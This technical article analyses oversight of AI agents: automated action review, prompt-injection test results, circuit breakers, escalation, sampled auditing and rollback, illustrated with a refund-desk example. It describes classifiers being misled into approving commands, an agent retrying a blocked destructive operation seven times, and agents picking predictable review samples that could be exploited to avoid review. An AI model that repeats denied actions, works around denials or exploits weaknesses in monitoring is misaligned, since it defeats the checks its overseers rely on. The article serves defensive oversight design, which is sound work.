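| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. Most of that reduction comes from the reviewer approving 99% of requests, but the snapshot doesn't show whether those 713 approvals were right.

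The safety evidence comes from synthetic tests. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overreaching actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in the three attack categories that OpenAI chose to combine, and 90.2% across all categories. The researchers attribute most of the extra misses to actions that weren't serious enough to block. The post doesn't include the number of test cases, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

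The false-positive rate is also uncertain. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% are false alarms only if the users were right to approve them, and people approve many things they shouldn't.

According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and tool results, and can occasionally look things up, but doesn't read the agent's hidden reasoning. This gives it more information than Anthropic's classifier has, but also exposes it to more text that an attacker may have influenced. OpenAI's testers found that Auto-review could be misled into approving commands, and classifiers of this kind offer no guarantee against that.

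OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate for overreach can't be fairly compared with Anthropic's 17%, because one figure comes from synthetic cases and the other from 52 real ones, and the two systems send different actions for review. Auto-review does not check for harm the agent does inside its sandbox.

In an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tested both products on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the automated check on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the check off, so the check had almost nothing left to stop, and the result reflects the underlying models more than the classifiers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which suggests that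 the review and sandbox together stop a large share of attacks. OpenAI has since released a new version.

### Showing the classifier what an action would do

Both classifiers judge an action mainly from text, so a command that runs code from another file can fool them as well as a human reviewer. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that would also destroy a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but harmless code.

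A system called Caper runs each command in an isolated container and records what happens before anyone else sees the result. A model then reads a short report of the effects and decides whether they fit the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if they fit; otherwise, it restores the container and tells the agent why.

| Check | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
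| Claude Code's automated check | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, with the report | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The first row used a small GPT-5.6 model as the classifier in place of Anthropic's own, so it doesn't measure the product most people use. The last two rows are more informative because they compare the same model with and without the report. Without the report, the model prevented much of the harm by blocking actions broadly, including most of the safe twins. It could distinguish harmful actions from their safe twins when it had the report.

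This is strong evidence that better information can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas a stricter instruction usually reduces one by increasing the other. But the tasks were designed around hidden effects, so the gain should be smaller on other tasks. On 682 more varied tasks, harm fell from 19.7% with no check to 6.7% with Caper. Each system ran each task only once.

A trial run isn't possible for every action. Caper turns off the container's network access because it can't retrieve data once it has been sent out, and a shop can't make a trial refund to see whether the customer deserved it. The shop can still give the classifier facts instead of the agent's account of them. For a proposed refund, the gateway could attach the order's age, any earlier refunds and the carrier's delivery record. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command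 that could discard it, and tells the classifier what it finds.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and ten are harmful. At Anthropic's March error rates, the check stops 83% of the harmful actions, or about eight, and 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 40. So only about one in six of the stopped actions is harmful.

In general, if *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

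h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

The result depends heavily on how common harmful actions are:

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

The uncertainty in the miss rate matters much less here. A true miss rate of 9% would give nine true alarms from the ten harmful actions, and a rate of 30% would give seven, in both cases against 40 false alarms. The false-positive rate matters a great deal, because Anthropic's first stage alone would raise about 849 false alarms to catch nine harmful actions. The second stage removes roughly 800 of those false alarms and loses about one true alarm.

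Reviewing 48 alarms at five minutes each takes four hours, which is far more manageable than reviewing 10,000 cases. But five out of six alarms will be false, and the reviewer may learn to dismiss them, just as people learn to click through approval requests. If the reviewer correctly upholds 60% of the true alarms, the check and the reviewer together stop only about five of the ten harmful actions, whereas refusing every flagged action would have stopped eight. Escalation is worthwhile when wrongly refusing work would cause serious problems, or when the reviewer can find information the classifier doesn't have.

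In a post about automated code review, OpenAI argues that precision, the share of alarms that are true, matters more for usability than catching every problem, because defences often fail by being impractical. This is a good reason to limit how many alarms are sent to people, but a weaker reason to let unusual actions run, since the software can refuse an action without interrupting anyone.

To tell whether a check is useful, someone has to review a sample of its denials and judge how many were right. The number of denials alone doesn't show this. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a denial, and presents this as evidence that the check is useful, but a check that raised only false alarms could produce the same figure.

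About 1% of the refund desk's refunds are wrong, or 20 a day. A false claim can read exactly like a true one, so a classifier would probably miss most of these errors. If it caught a quarter of them and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the correct refunds, the shop would get five true alarms and eight false ones a day. Checking them would take just over an hour, and more than a third would be real errors.

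### Choosing a response

A trigger can lead to several responses, which differ in how much they stop.

| Response | What stops | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Deny and continue | One action | The agent chose the wrong card and can use the right one |
| Pause | The session, with its progress saved | The carrier's records are unavailable for ten minutes |
| Escalate | The action, until a person decides | The customer disputes the carrier's delivery record |
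| Halt the class | Every copy of the agent issuing refunds | Refunds to unrelated customers start going wrong together |

Both coding products usually respond by denying the action and letting the agent try another way. A false alarm then usually loses the agent only one attempt. If every alarm ended the session, many long tasks would not finish. In a harmless session of 200 checked actions, a 0.4% false-positive rate gives a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials.

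An agent that is denied an action may find another way to do the same harm, so both companies return the reason for the denial with an instruction not to work around it. OpenAI tells the agent to either continue with a "materially safer" alternative or stop and ask. The agent may ignore this, like any instruction, so its next attempt has to go through the same check.

A pause suits a problem that is likely to clear up soon. The software should repeat its checks after the pause, as with a queued refund. If the problem needs judgement, the session should go to a person, along with enough information for them to decide. Podala Narasimha lists who made the request, the agent's reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change among the details to include.

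The person's decision should cover only the action they reviewed. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway ties each approval to a digital fingerprint of the tool and its arguments, so approval for a $60 refund can't be used for a $90 one. The approval also expires. OpenAI's version allows one retry of the exact action that Auto-review denied. Auto-review checks the retry too, and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

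Halting a whole class of actions makes sense when one cause is probably affecting many of them. The operator should cut off access from outside the agent, so that the halt works even if the agent doesn't cooperate. For a Kubernetes agent, Podala Narasimha recommends a single rehearsed procedure that revokes its identity, shuts down its running copies, isolates its network and ends its sessions at the gateway. The refund shop could revoke the credential that the gateway uses for refunds, which would leave order lookups working.

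### Circuit breakers

One denial is often a false alarm, but repeated denials suggest something is wrong with the session. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of coding agents, a gate blocked one agent's attempt at a destructive operation seven times in a single run.

Claude Code counts denials and switches back to asking the user after three in a row or 20 in total. The first limit catches an agent that keeps trying to get past one obstacle, and the second catches one whose denials are spread among harmless actions. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn, its work on the latest instruction, after three consecutive denials or ten in the last 50 reviews. A running total will eventually reach its limit in a long enough session, while Codex's 50-review window excludes older denials.

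False alarms cluster in practice. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so it keeps making the same mistake. If false alarms were independent, three in a row at a rate of 0.4% would happen about once in 16 million sets of three actions, and 20 in total would take about 5,000 checked actions. Because they cluster, a tripped breaker is a good reason to look at the session but weak evidence that the agent has gone wrong.

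The limit also doesn't guarantee that a harmful action fails. If the check has an independent 17% chance of missing each harmful action, an agent that tries three has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. A classifier that catches an action once will probably catch a repeat, so the real chance may be lower, but a limit of three is still safer than a limit of ten.

Repeated failures are worth counting as well as denials. Podala Narasimha gives the example of an agent that keeps restarting a service whose real problem is a database it relies on. The policy may permit every restart, so no denial occurs. The proposed breaker opens after repeated failed repairs of the same object, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that prompted it, and hands the incident to a person. The refund desk could do the same after three failed attempts to refund one order.

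A session limit misses a fault that causes one denial in each of many conversations, so the shop needs a second breaker that counts across all copies of the agent. With 13 alarms a day arriving at random, five within one clock hour would happen by chance about twice a year, so five is a reasonable threshold for halting refunds and investigating.

The shop can use the same breaker to decide what to do when the agent reaches its hourly cap. If denials and other behaviour look normal, holding refunds in the queue is enough. If the agent is also trying tools it has never used or looking up orders at an unusual rate, the shop should stop the agent completely, because even lookups could expose customers' data. After finding the cause, the shop could restart the agent with a low cap and raise it over a few hours.

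### When nobody answers

An escalation only works if someone responds. The refund agent runs 24 hours a day, but a reviewer on one eight-hour shift is absent for two-thirds of that time. Of 13 alarms a day, about nine would arrive when no reviewer is on shift.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that approval requests specify what happens if nobody responds in time, though this rests on a single practitioner's article. Silence should never count as approval, because flagged actions would then be most likely to run at night, when nobody is watching. AWS's advice to try a second reviewer and then fail safely suits most cases. For the shop, failing safely means the refund stays unpaid, the customer is told that a person will look at it, and the agent moves on to the next conversation.

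Refusing an action isn't always safer than allowing it. If a security agent finds an intruder on a machine at 3 a.m., waiting until morning could be worse than disconnecting the machine by mistake. If the disconnection meets Ghanem's condition of tested automatic restoration, the operator can authorise it in advance, and the agent can disconnect the machine if no one has responded when the time limit expires.

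The classifier can also fail to answer. If Claude Code requests a verdict from Anthropic's server and gets none, it denies the action. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. This separation also helps the operator, because a broken connection would otherwise look like a burst of dangerous behaviour and could trip a breaker that counts denials.

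Unattended runs are the hardest case because there may be nobody to ask. In March 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code ended the process when such a run reached its limit on denials. The current documentation says that Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. The change prevents a few false alarms from ruining an overnight job, but the limit no longer stops the run. An operator who wants the run to stop after repeated denials has to count them outside the agent and end the process from there.

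For the refund desk, stopping the agent unnecessarily usually does less harm than letting it run with a fault. If a breaker trips at 2 a.m. and nobody arrives until 9 a.m., about 583 refunds are late. If the agent keeps running with a serious fault, it could lose up to $6,000 an hour under the hourly cap, or $42,000 by 9 a.m. The shop should also test whether its alerts reach anyone by tripping the breaker on purpose one night and timing how long someone takes to respond.

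## Sampling: reviewing a fraction of completed actions

In sampled review, people or software check a chosen fraction of the agent's completed actions. This can catch mistakes that the controls described so far miss. For example, a false claim about a missing parcel can get past all of them, but a reviewer who later reads the whole conversation may work out that the refund was wrong.

Random sampling selects actions for review whether or not they show the signs of trouble that set off exception triggers, so it can turn up faults that nobody wrote a trigger for. Financial auditors divide their work in a similar way. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, notes that an auditor often knows which transactions are more likely to be wrong. It describes sampling as especially useful for the others, about which the auditor has no special knowledge.

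The list the shop samples from also limits which errors it can find. The standard warns that an auditor can't find missing entries by sampling the recorded ones. Likewise, a sample of paid refunds can't reveal customers whom the agent wrongly turned away. The shop has to sample from all conversations to find them.

### Why flagged cases don't reveal the miss rate

Suppose, as before, that the refund classifier raises 13 alarms a day and a reviewer finds that five are real. The shop knows what share of its alarms are real, but not how many wrong refunds the classifier missed, because the reviewer's queue would look the same whether it missed 15 or 150.

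*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines test conversations with an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The system's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but an analyst who read them found 23 distinct defects. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a hard-coded check. A model also graded the conversations. In one set of 220, its notes recorded a suspected bug in 125, but nobody had connected those notes to the gate.

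A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, recovers the true fault rate from a check with known error rates. If *a* is the share of actions the check flags, *r* the share of faulty actions it flags and *s* the share of good actions it passes, the fault rate is

(a + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

For the refund classifier, a is 0.65%, r is 25% and s is about 99.6%, which gives a fault rate of about 1%. But r is one minus the miss rate, so the shop would need to know the miss rate already, and that is the number it is trying to find. When a gate flags nothing, as in Zhang and colleagues' batch, the numerator is zero or negative whatever the true rate is.

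The shop can estimate the miss rate by reviewing refunds that the classifier didn't flag. Suppose it draws 100 of them at random each day, and careful reviewers find 23 wrong ones among the 3,000 drawn in a month. That is about 0.77%, which implies about 15 wrong refunds among the 1,987 that go unflagged each day. The classifier correctly flags another five, so the agent proposes about 20 wrong refunds a day and the classifier misses about 75% of them.

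### The chance of finding a fault

Let *p* be the share of completed refunds that are wrong, *q* the chance that a reviewer recognises a wrong one, and *n* the number reviewed. A randomly chosen refund leads to a finding only if it is wrong and the reviewer notices, which has probability pq. The probability of no finding is therefore 1 − pq for one refund and (1 − pq)^n for n independent ones, so the chance of finding at least one fault is

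1 − (1 − pq)^n

The table shows the result for 100 reviews a day.

| Wrong refunds among the day's 2,000 | Perfect reviewers | Reviewers who catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (10%) | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| 20 (1%) | 63% | 39% |
| 2 (0.1%) | 10% | 5% |

At five minutes each, 100 reviews take 8 hours and 20 minutes, or roughly one person's working day. A day's sample is enough to find common faults, and would almost certainly include refunds from the misread returns policy, which the caps and hourly counts missed. If 1% of actions are faulty and reviewers catch only half of the faults they see, a week's 700 reviews still have a 97% chance of finding at least one.

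The formula doesn't include the total number of refunds. The PCAOB standard similarly says that population size has virtually no effect on the sample needed, unless the population is very small. Reviewing a fixed percentage of everything is therefore a poor rule. At 5%, the shop would review 100 refunds a day but only two actions from a class with 40 a day, even if that class could do more damage.

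Reviewing more cases also can't make up for a reviewer who doesn't recognise the fault. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two annotators separately read the same 80 conversations without seeing the model's grades. One flagged 15 and the other nine, with eight in common. Seven of the eight disputed conversations proved to be genuinely defective, bringing the total to 15, of which the less thorough annotator caught only eight or nine. The shop can estimate q by having two reviewers independently check some of the same refunds, or by planting known-wrong refunds in the sample. Comparing two reviewers will overestimate q if some faults are hard for both to spot.

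### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers find nothing wrong in n refunds. If they are perfect and the true fault rate is p, a clean sample has probability (1 − p)^n. The shop can rule out, with 95% confidence, any fault rate that would make this probability less than 5%. To rule out rates of p or higher, it needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this gives 298.1, so the shop needs 299 clean reviews. As a shortcut, n clean reviews put the fault rate below about 3/n. If reviewers recognise only half of the faults, the requirement rises to 598. Even with perfect reviewers, a single fault in the sample raises it from 299 to 473. The shop can't discard the sample and start again after each fault, because an agent that gets exactly 1% of refunds wrong has about a one in 20 chance of producing 299 clean ones on each attempt, and would eventually pass.

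In a PCAOB example with a tolerable deviation rate of 5%, the auditor may accept the result if 60 items show no deviations. By the formula, a 5% rate would produce such a sample only 4.6% of the time. Two or more deviations may make the risk unacceptable. Shorter clean runs are much weaker evidence. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) points out that ten clean approvals in a row can't exclude a failure rate as high as 25.9%, which matters when operators use such runs to justify more autonomy.

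If the shop draws the sample at random, the bound holds for the refunds in the period it sampled, even if the faults came in clusters. Applying the bound to next week's refunds requires a stronger assumption. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define a process as in statistical control if each item has the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. An agent's refunds can easily violate both conditions. One misunderstood rule affects every refund it applies to, and a group of fraudsters may send fifty false claims in an afternoon.

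A model or prompt update also breaks the assumption, because the earlier reviews were of a different agent. If 250 of the 299 clean reviews came before the update, only 49 apply to the current version, and its fault rate could still be as high as 5.9%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that the underlying model can change while its public name stays the same. The shop should record the exact version with each review if the provider discloses it, and start a new count whenever the version changes.

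Factories faced a similar problem long before AI agents. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to decide from a sample whether to accept a whole batch of goods, at the lowest inspection cost. Dodge later designed a plan for continuous production, which *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes. The inspector checks every unit until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a fraction, and returns to checking every unit after finding a defect. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan limits the average share of shipped units that are defective even when production is not in statistical control, although the limit differs from the one Dodge calculated.

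After an update, the shop could use this plan by reviewing every refund until 50 in a row are correct, then reviewing 5% of later refunds. With perfect reviewers and a 1% fault rate, it would take about 65 reviews on average to reach 50 in a row. If the update had raised the fault rate to 10%, it would take about 1,930, nearly a day's refunds, so the shop would soon see that something was wrong. Dodge's guarantee doesn't fully apply here because a factory inspector can remove a bad unit before it ships, while the shop reviews refunds it has already paid.

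### Choosing which actions to review

Software outside the agent should draw the sample. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), researchers told agents to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, chosen at random. When the requests had no identifiers, four models selected none of 384. With identifiers, they selected 78 in 2,304 answers, and every selection followed a simple rule, such as the request number being divisible by 100. A customer who knew the rule and could influence the identifier could avoid review. An ordinary random number generator doesn't have this weakness if it runs after the action is complete and the agent can't see the result in advance.

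In a simple random sample, every refund has the same chance of selection, so the share of wrong refunds in the sample directly estimates the share overall. But if 1% of refunds are wrong, about 99 of every 100 reviews will find no error.

A stratified sample divides the refunds into groups and draws a set number from each. Suppose the shop does half of its reviews on accounts with a history of disputed claims, which receive a tenth of the refunds. After 20 days, the results might look like this:

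| Accounts | Refunds | Reviewed | Found wrong | Refunds each fault represents | Estimated wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed claims | 4,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| All others | 36,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 36 | 180 |
| Total | 40,000 | 2,000 | 65 | | 420 |

Reviewers found 65 faults in 2,000 reviews, or 3.25%, which overstates the agent's fault rate because the shop oversampled disputed accounts. To correct for this, the shop counts each fault as one divided by that refund's chance of selection. A fault on a disputed account had a one in four chance of selection and counts as four, while a fault on any other account had a one in 36 chance and counts as 36. The estimate is 420 wrong refunds in 40,000, or 1.05%.

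A simple random sample of the same size would have found only about 21 faults, so stratifying tripled the number the shop could investigate. However, it made the estimate for ordinary accounts less certain. The five faults found in their sample are compatible with an expected number from about 1.6 to 11.7, so those accounts could have received between about 60 and 420 wrong refunds.

Risk-weighted sampling varies the chance of selection from one action to another. One version that the PCAOB lists makes the chance proportional to the dollar amount. If the shop selects refunds at a rate of one per $800 paid, it still reviews about 100 a day, but a $150 refund has a 19% chance of selection and a $10 refund has a 1.25% chance. Each completely unjustified refund in the sample represents $800 of losses, whatever its size. This method suits a shop that mainly wants to know how much money it is losing,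 but would be slow to find a scheme that uses many small refunds.

The weight can also come from a model. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), a confidence score helps decide which of an AI system's decisions an auditor reviews, and errors are visible only in the audited decisions. If the shop never reviewed high-confidence refunds, it couldn't learn that the confidence was misplaced. It also couldn't correct its estimates, because the correction divides by each refund's chance of selection, which would be zero for those refunds. Every refund therefore needs some chance of selection, however safe it looks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) similarly recommends choosing some audits at random or by strata, even where auditors choose most cases themselves, so that organisations can track trends.

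Sometimes a reviewer can't judge a selected refund because its records are missing. Skipping such refunds would bias the result if missing records are more common among faulty ones. The PCAOB says auditors who can't test a selected item should ordinarily count it as a deviation.

### Rare and severe errors

Sampling is likely to miss a rare fault, however serious it is. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that reviewing a random 10% of items has a better than 99% chance of selecting at least one bad item if there are fifty, but only a 10% chance if there is just one.

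Suppose one of the 60,000 emails the agent sends each month contains another customer's order history. If the shop reviews 5% of emails, it has a 5% chance of catching it in a given month and would take 20 months on average to find the first case. To show with 95% confidence that such emails occur less than once in 60,000, the shop would have to review about 180,000 emails without finding one, which would take almost five years at 100 a day.

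A sample can also badly underestimate the average loss. If one action in 10,000 costs $50,000, the agent loses an average of $10,000 over its 2,000 daily actions, far more than the $800 in ordinary wrong refunds. A daily sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including one of these expensive actions, so in most months the reviewers would report that losses were small.

The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one large enough to exceed the tolerable error by itself. Agent actions of this kind need a control that applies before they run, like the shop's approval rule for refunds over $150.

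### Whether sampling catches more than approval

Ghanem hypothesizes that when there are many actions and the machine's error rate is fixed, auditing a sample of bounded autonomous actions has a higher "effective catch rate" than asking a person to approve each one. The paper cites research on complacency in support but doesn't test the hypothesis. Evidence that the catch rate of per-action approval doesn't fall as volume rises would refute it.

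Whether the hypothesis is plausible depends on what counts as a catch. If a catch means a person spotting an individual wrong action, sampling catches more only when the share reviewed, multiplied by the chance of recognising a fault, exceeds the approver's catch rate. In the time it takes to spend 30 seconds on each of 2,000 refunds, reviewers could spend five minutes on each of 200, or 10%. If they recognised 80% of the faults they saw, they would catch 8% of all wrong refunds. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands overall but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Since 8% falls between those figures, either method could catch more. Approval also stops a wrong refund before the shop pays it.

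The case for sampling is stronger if errors that the shop finds by following up also count as catches. A reviewer with five minutes can work out that a refund was wrong because the agent applied a 60-day limit instead of a 30-day one. The shop can then search all its refunds, including the 90% that nobody reviewed, for others on orders older than 30 days. An approver with 30 seconds might refuse a few of these refunds without noticing the pattern. But following up helps only with errors that share a cause, and false claims from unrelated customers don't.

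In a fair test, both groups would have the same caps, allow-list and staff hours, since otherwise different limits on the agent could explain the difference in results. Testers would plant wrong refunds in both queues, some with a common cause and some without, and count the errors reviewers spotted and the ones they found by following up.

### When a model reviews every action

A model could review all 2,000 refunds at low cost, but a sample may still be needed because the model could make the same mistakes as the agent. With a 1% fault rate, the detection formula gives an 86% chance of at least one finding a day even if the model recognises only 10% of faults, but it assumes that every fault is equally recognisable. If the model misreads the returns policy in the same way as the agent, q is zero for the affected refunds, and reviewing more of them doesn't help.

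The most relevant measurements come from a simulated refund support desk. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) copied correct runs and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a skipped eligibility check or an invented promise in the reply, so every label was exact. The test used 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones, with graders based on small open models of 14 billion and 8 billion parameters.

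| Grader | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 66.7% | 0% |
| 14B model, sees only the request and reply | 61.3% | 33% |
| 14B model, checks every step | 85.7% | 0% |
| Majority vote of three runs of that step-checking model | 84.3% | 1% |
| 8B model, checks every step | 99.0% | 100% |

The result in the second row is weaker than it looks because four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged. For those faults, the grader received the same text as in the clean run and flagged both equally often. The 8B model flagged everything, which made it useless. The 14B model did much better when it checked each step, catching all the faults that left the reply unchanged, but it missed most of the invented promises. Of four invented sentences, it flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 faulty runs.

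The grader raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If the refund desk had the same mix of faults, with 20 wrong refunds a day, the grader would catch about 17 of them and raise between zero and 71 false alarms. Stronger models may do better, but the majority-vote result shows that asking the same model again adds little when it tends to repeat its mistakes.

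Different grading methods can also fail together. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared graders of agents that operate phone apps. The best had 90.9% accuracy and closely matched human estimates of how often 24 agents succeeded. But the researchers also found "hard-core failures", cases that at least four of five other grading methods got wrong.

Ghanem offers a way to measure this problem between an agent and its reviewer. For each case *x*, let *b*(x) be the probability that the agent makes an error and *t*(x) the probability that the reviewer misses it. The share of cases in which an error gets past both is

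average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for the agent also tend to be hard for the reviewer. Suppose 200 of the shop's 2,000 daily refunds are ambiguous, and the agent makes 16 of its 20 errors on those. The grader misses 60% of errors in ambiguous refunds and 10% in the others. If the shop tests the grader by planting errors in randomly chosen refunds, it measures a miss rate of 15% and expects three of the agent's 20 errors to get through. About ten do, because most of the agent's errors are in the cases where the grader is weakest.

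Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, ρ, is the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors divided by its miss rate on independently planted ones. Here it is 50% divided by 15%, or 3.3. A ratio of 1 means the agent and reviewer fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. The gap between the two miss rates also limits the conclusions we can draw from the *trajectory-judge* results, since the planted faults differ from the ones an agent would make by itself.

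There is some evidence that models share errors. Ghanem cites a study by Goel and colleagues which found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Another study, by Nogueira and colleagues, had models write programs and found that a majority vote of five improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the errors were independent. Neither study tested a support agent and its grader. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models an audit by a second agent from the same model family, which catches at most 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed. The paper uses assumed rather than measured inputs, so the figure only illustrates how severe the problem could be.

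A grader from a different company may help, but Ghanem warns that companies train on much of the same public text. Fixed rules are more independent for the faults they cover. A program that compares the order date with the 30-day limit won't repeat the agent's misreading, as long as the programmer understood the policy.

The shop still needs people to review a random sample, partly to measure the grader. They should record their own judgement before seeing the grader's, because Ghanem expects reviewers who see it first to repeat more of the grader's mistakes. If 20 days of review uncover 20 wrong refunds and the grader had flagged ten of them, its miss rate on the agent's own errors is 50%, with a plausible range of 27% to 73%. Dividing that range by the grader's 15% miss rate on planted errors gives a ρ between about 1.8 and 4.9. Ghanem recommends measuring ρ again whenever either model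 changes.

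## Rollback paths: undoing or compensating for wrong actions

The money has usually gone by the time reviewers find a wrong refund in a sample. The shop's options then depend on what it prepared before the agent acted.

After an agent takes a wrong action, a shop can sometimes restore the earlier state exactly, for example by copying back a phone number that the agent overwrote. Otherwise it may have to compensate, which doesn't fully undo the harm. A customer refunded after a wrong charge has still gone without the money for a few days. Delayed commitment holds an action for a while before it takes effect, so the shop can still cancel it. For example, the shop can easily stop an email waiting in an outbox but can't recall it after delivery. Delay is therefore the main protection for actions that nobody can undo, and it lasts only until the hold ends.

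### What exact restoration requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the full prior state, in a version history or a copy made before the action. The actor must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

A log that contains the old phone number meets only the first requirement. If the agent can't restore the number, someone else has to. If a courier has already called the wrong person, correcting the record doesn't undo the call.

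Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by how far someone can undo them. The last column applies their scheme to the shop.

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act without asking | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements | Act, then notify | Editing a delivery note after saving the old text |
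| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Charging a card by mistake |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Paying a refund the shop doesn't owe |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the action or make up for it | Never act autonomously | Emailing one customer's order history to another |

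A paid refund falls in R3 because the shop needs the customer's cooperation to get the money back. Applied strictly, the policy would require approval for all 2,000 refunds a day unless the shop made them easier to reverse.

If an operator claims R1 because it copies the data first, the scheme also requires the software to confirm that the copy exists before the action runs. Without that confirmation, the action returns to its stricter class.

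Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers. They put 333 in R0, the label for tools that change nothing. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 as R4, 39 as R3, 18 as R2 and only 31 as R1. Each label reflects the broadest thing a tool can do, so many individual calls to an R4 tool may be harmless.

These labels are draft judgements made with the help of AI. To check them, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Sufi's ratings matched the draft for 75 tools (50.7%), were higher for 67 and lower for six. Sufi is one of the two authors and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools, so the check wasn't independent. The 50.7% also doesn't estimate the accuracy of the whole registry, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools.

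The disagreement matters most for R1, the class in which an agent may change things without asking. All 31 of the draft's R1 tools were in the sample, but Sufi's ratings put only two tools in that class. Whether an action can be undone can also depend on conditions. In the authors' browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An operator should test recovery on its own systems before relying on a label.

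### Restoring a snapshot can erase later work

Meeting the three requirements isn't enough if other people have changed the same data since the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files that an agent had edited. They compared three ways to recover: restoring a saved copy of the whole file, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since, and a three-way merge. The merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to identify the agent's changes. Each cell gives the result for all four files.

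| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases their work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases their work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

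When the safer methods leave the file unchanged, the agent's mistake remains until a person resolves it. This is slower, but nobody loses work without knowing it.

Git, the version-control system most programmers use, had a similar problem. The usual command for undoing the latest commit (a saved set of changes) worked when the agent's commit was the latest. Once a colleague had added another, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Undoing a commit made in the middle of a merge also lost Git's record that the merge was under way.

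The researchers then had an agent's tool create a table in SQLite, a small database program, and added a row as another user might. Deleting the table erased the row but returned the database to its exact original state. A test that only compared the database before and after would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

SQLite's rollback command couldn't reverse the agent's updates either, because the tool had made each one permanent before returning. A conditional reverse update did work. It writes the old value back only if the record still contains the value the agent wrote. If someone had changed the record again, the update left the newer value in place.

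Suppose the refund agent puts wrong phone numbers on 30 accounts at 9 a.m., and the shop notices at 3 p.m. Restoring the 9 a.m. database would fix the numbers but erase every order since then and the records of about 500 refunds. The agent could then pay those refunds again, at a cost of up to $20,000, because it would find no record of them. If the shop saves the old value with each edit, it can reverse just the 30 changes and skip any account whose owner has since corrected the number.

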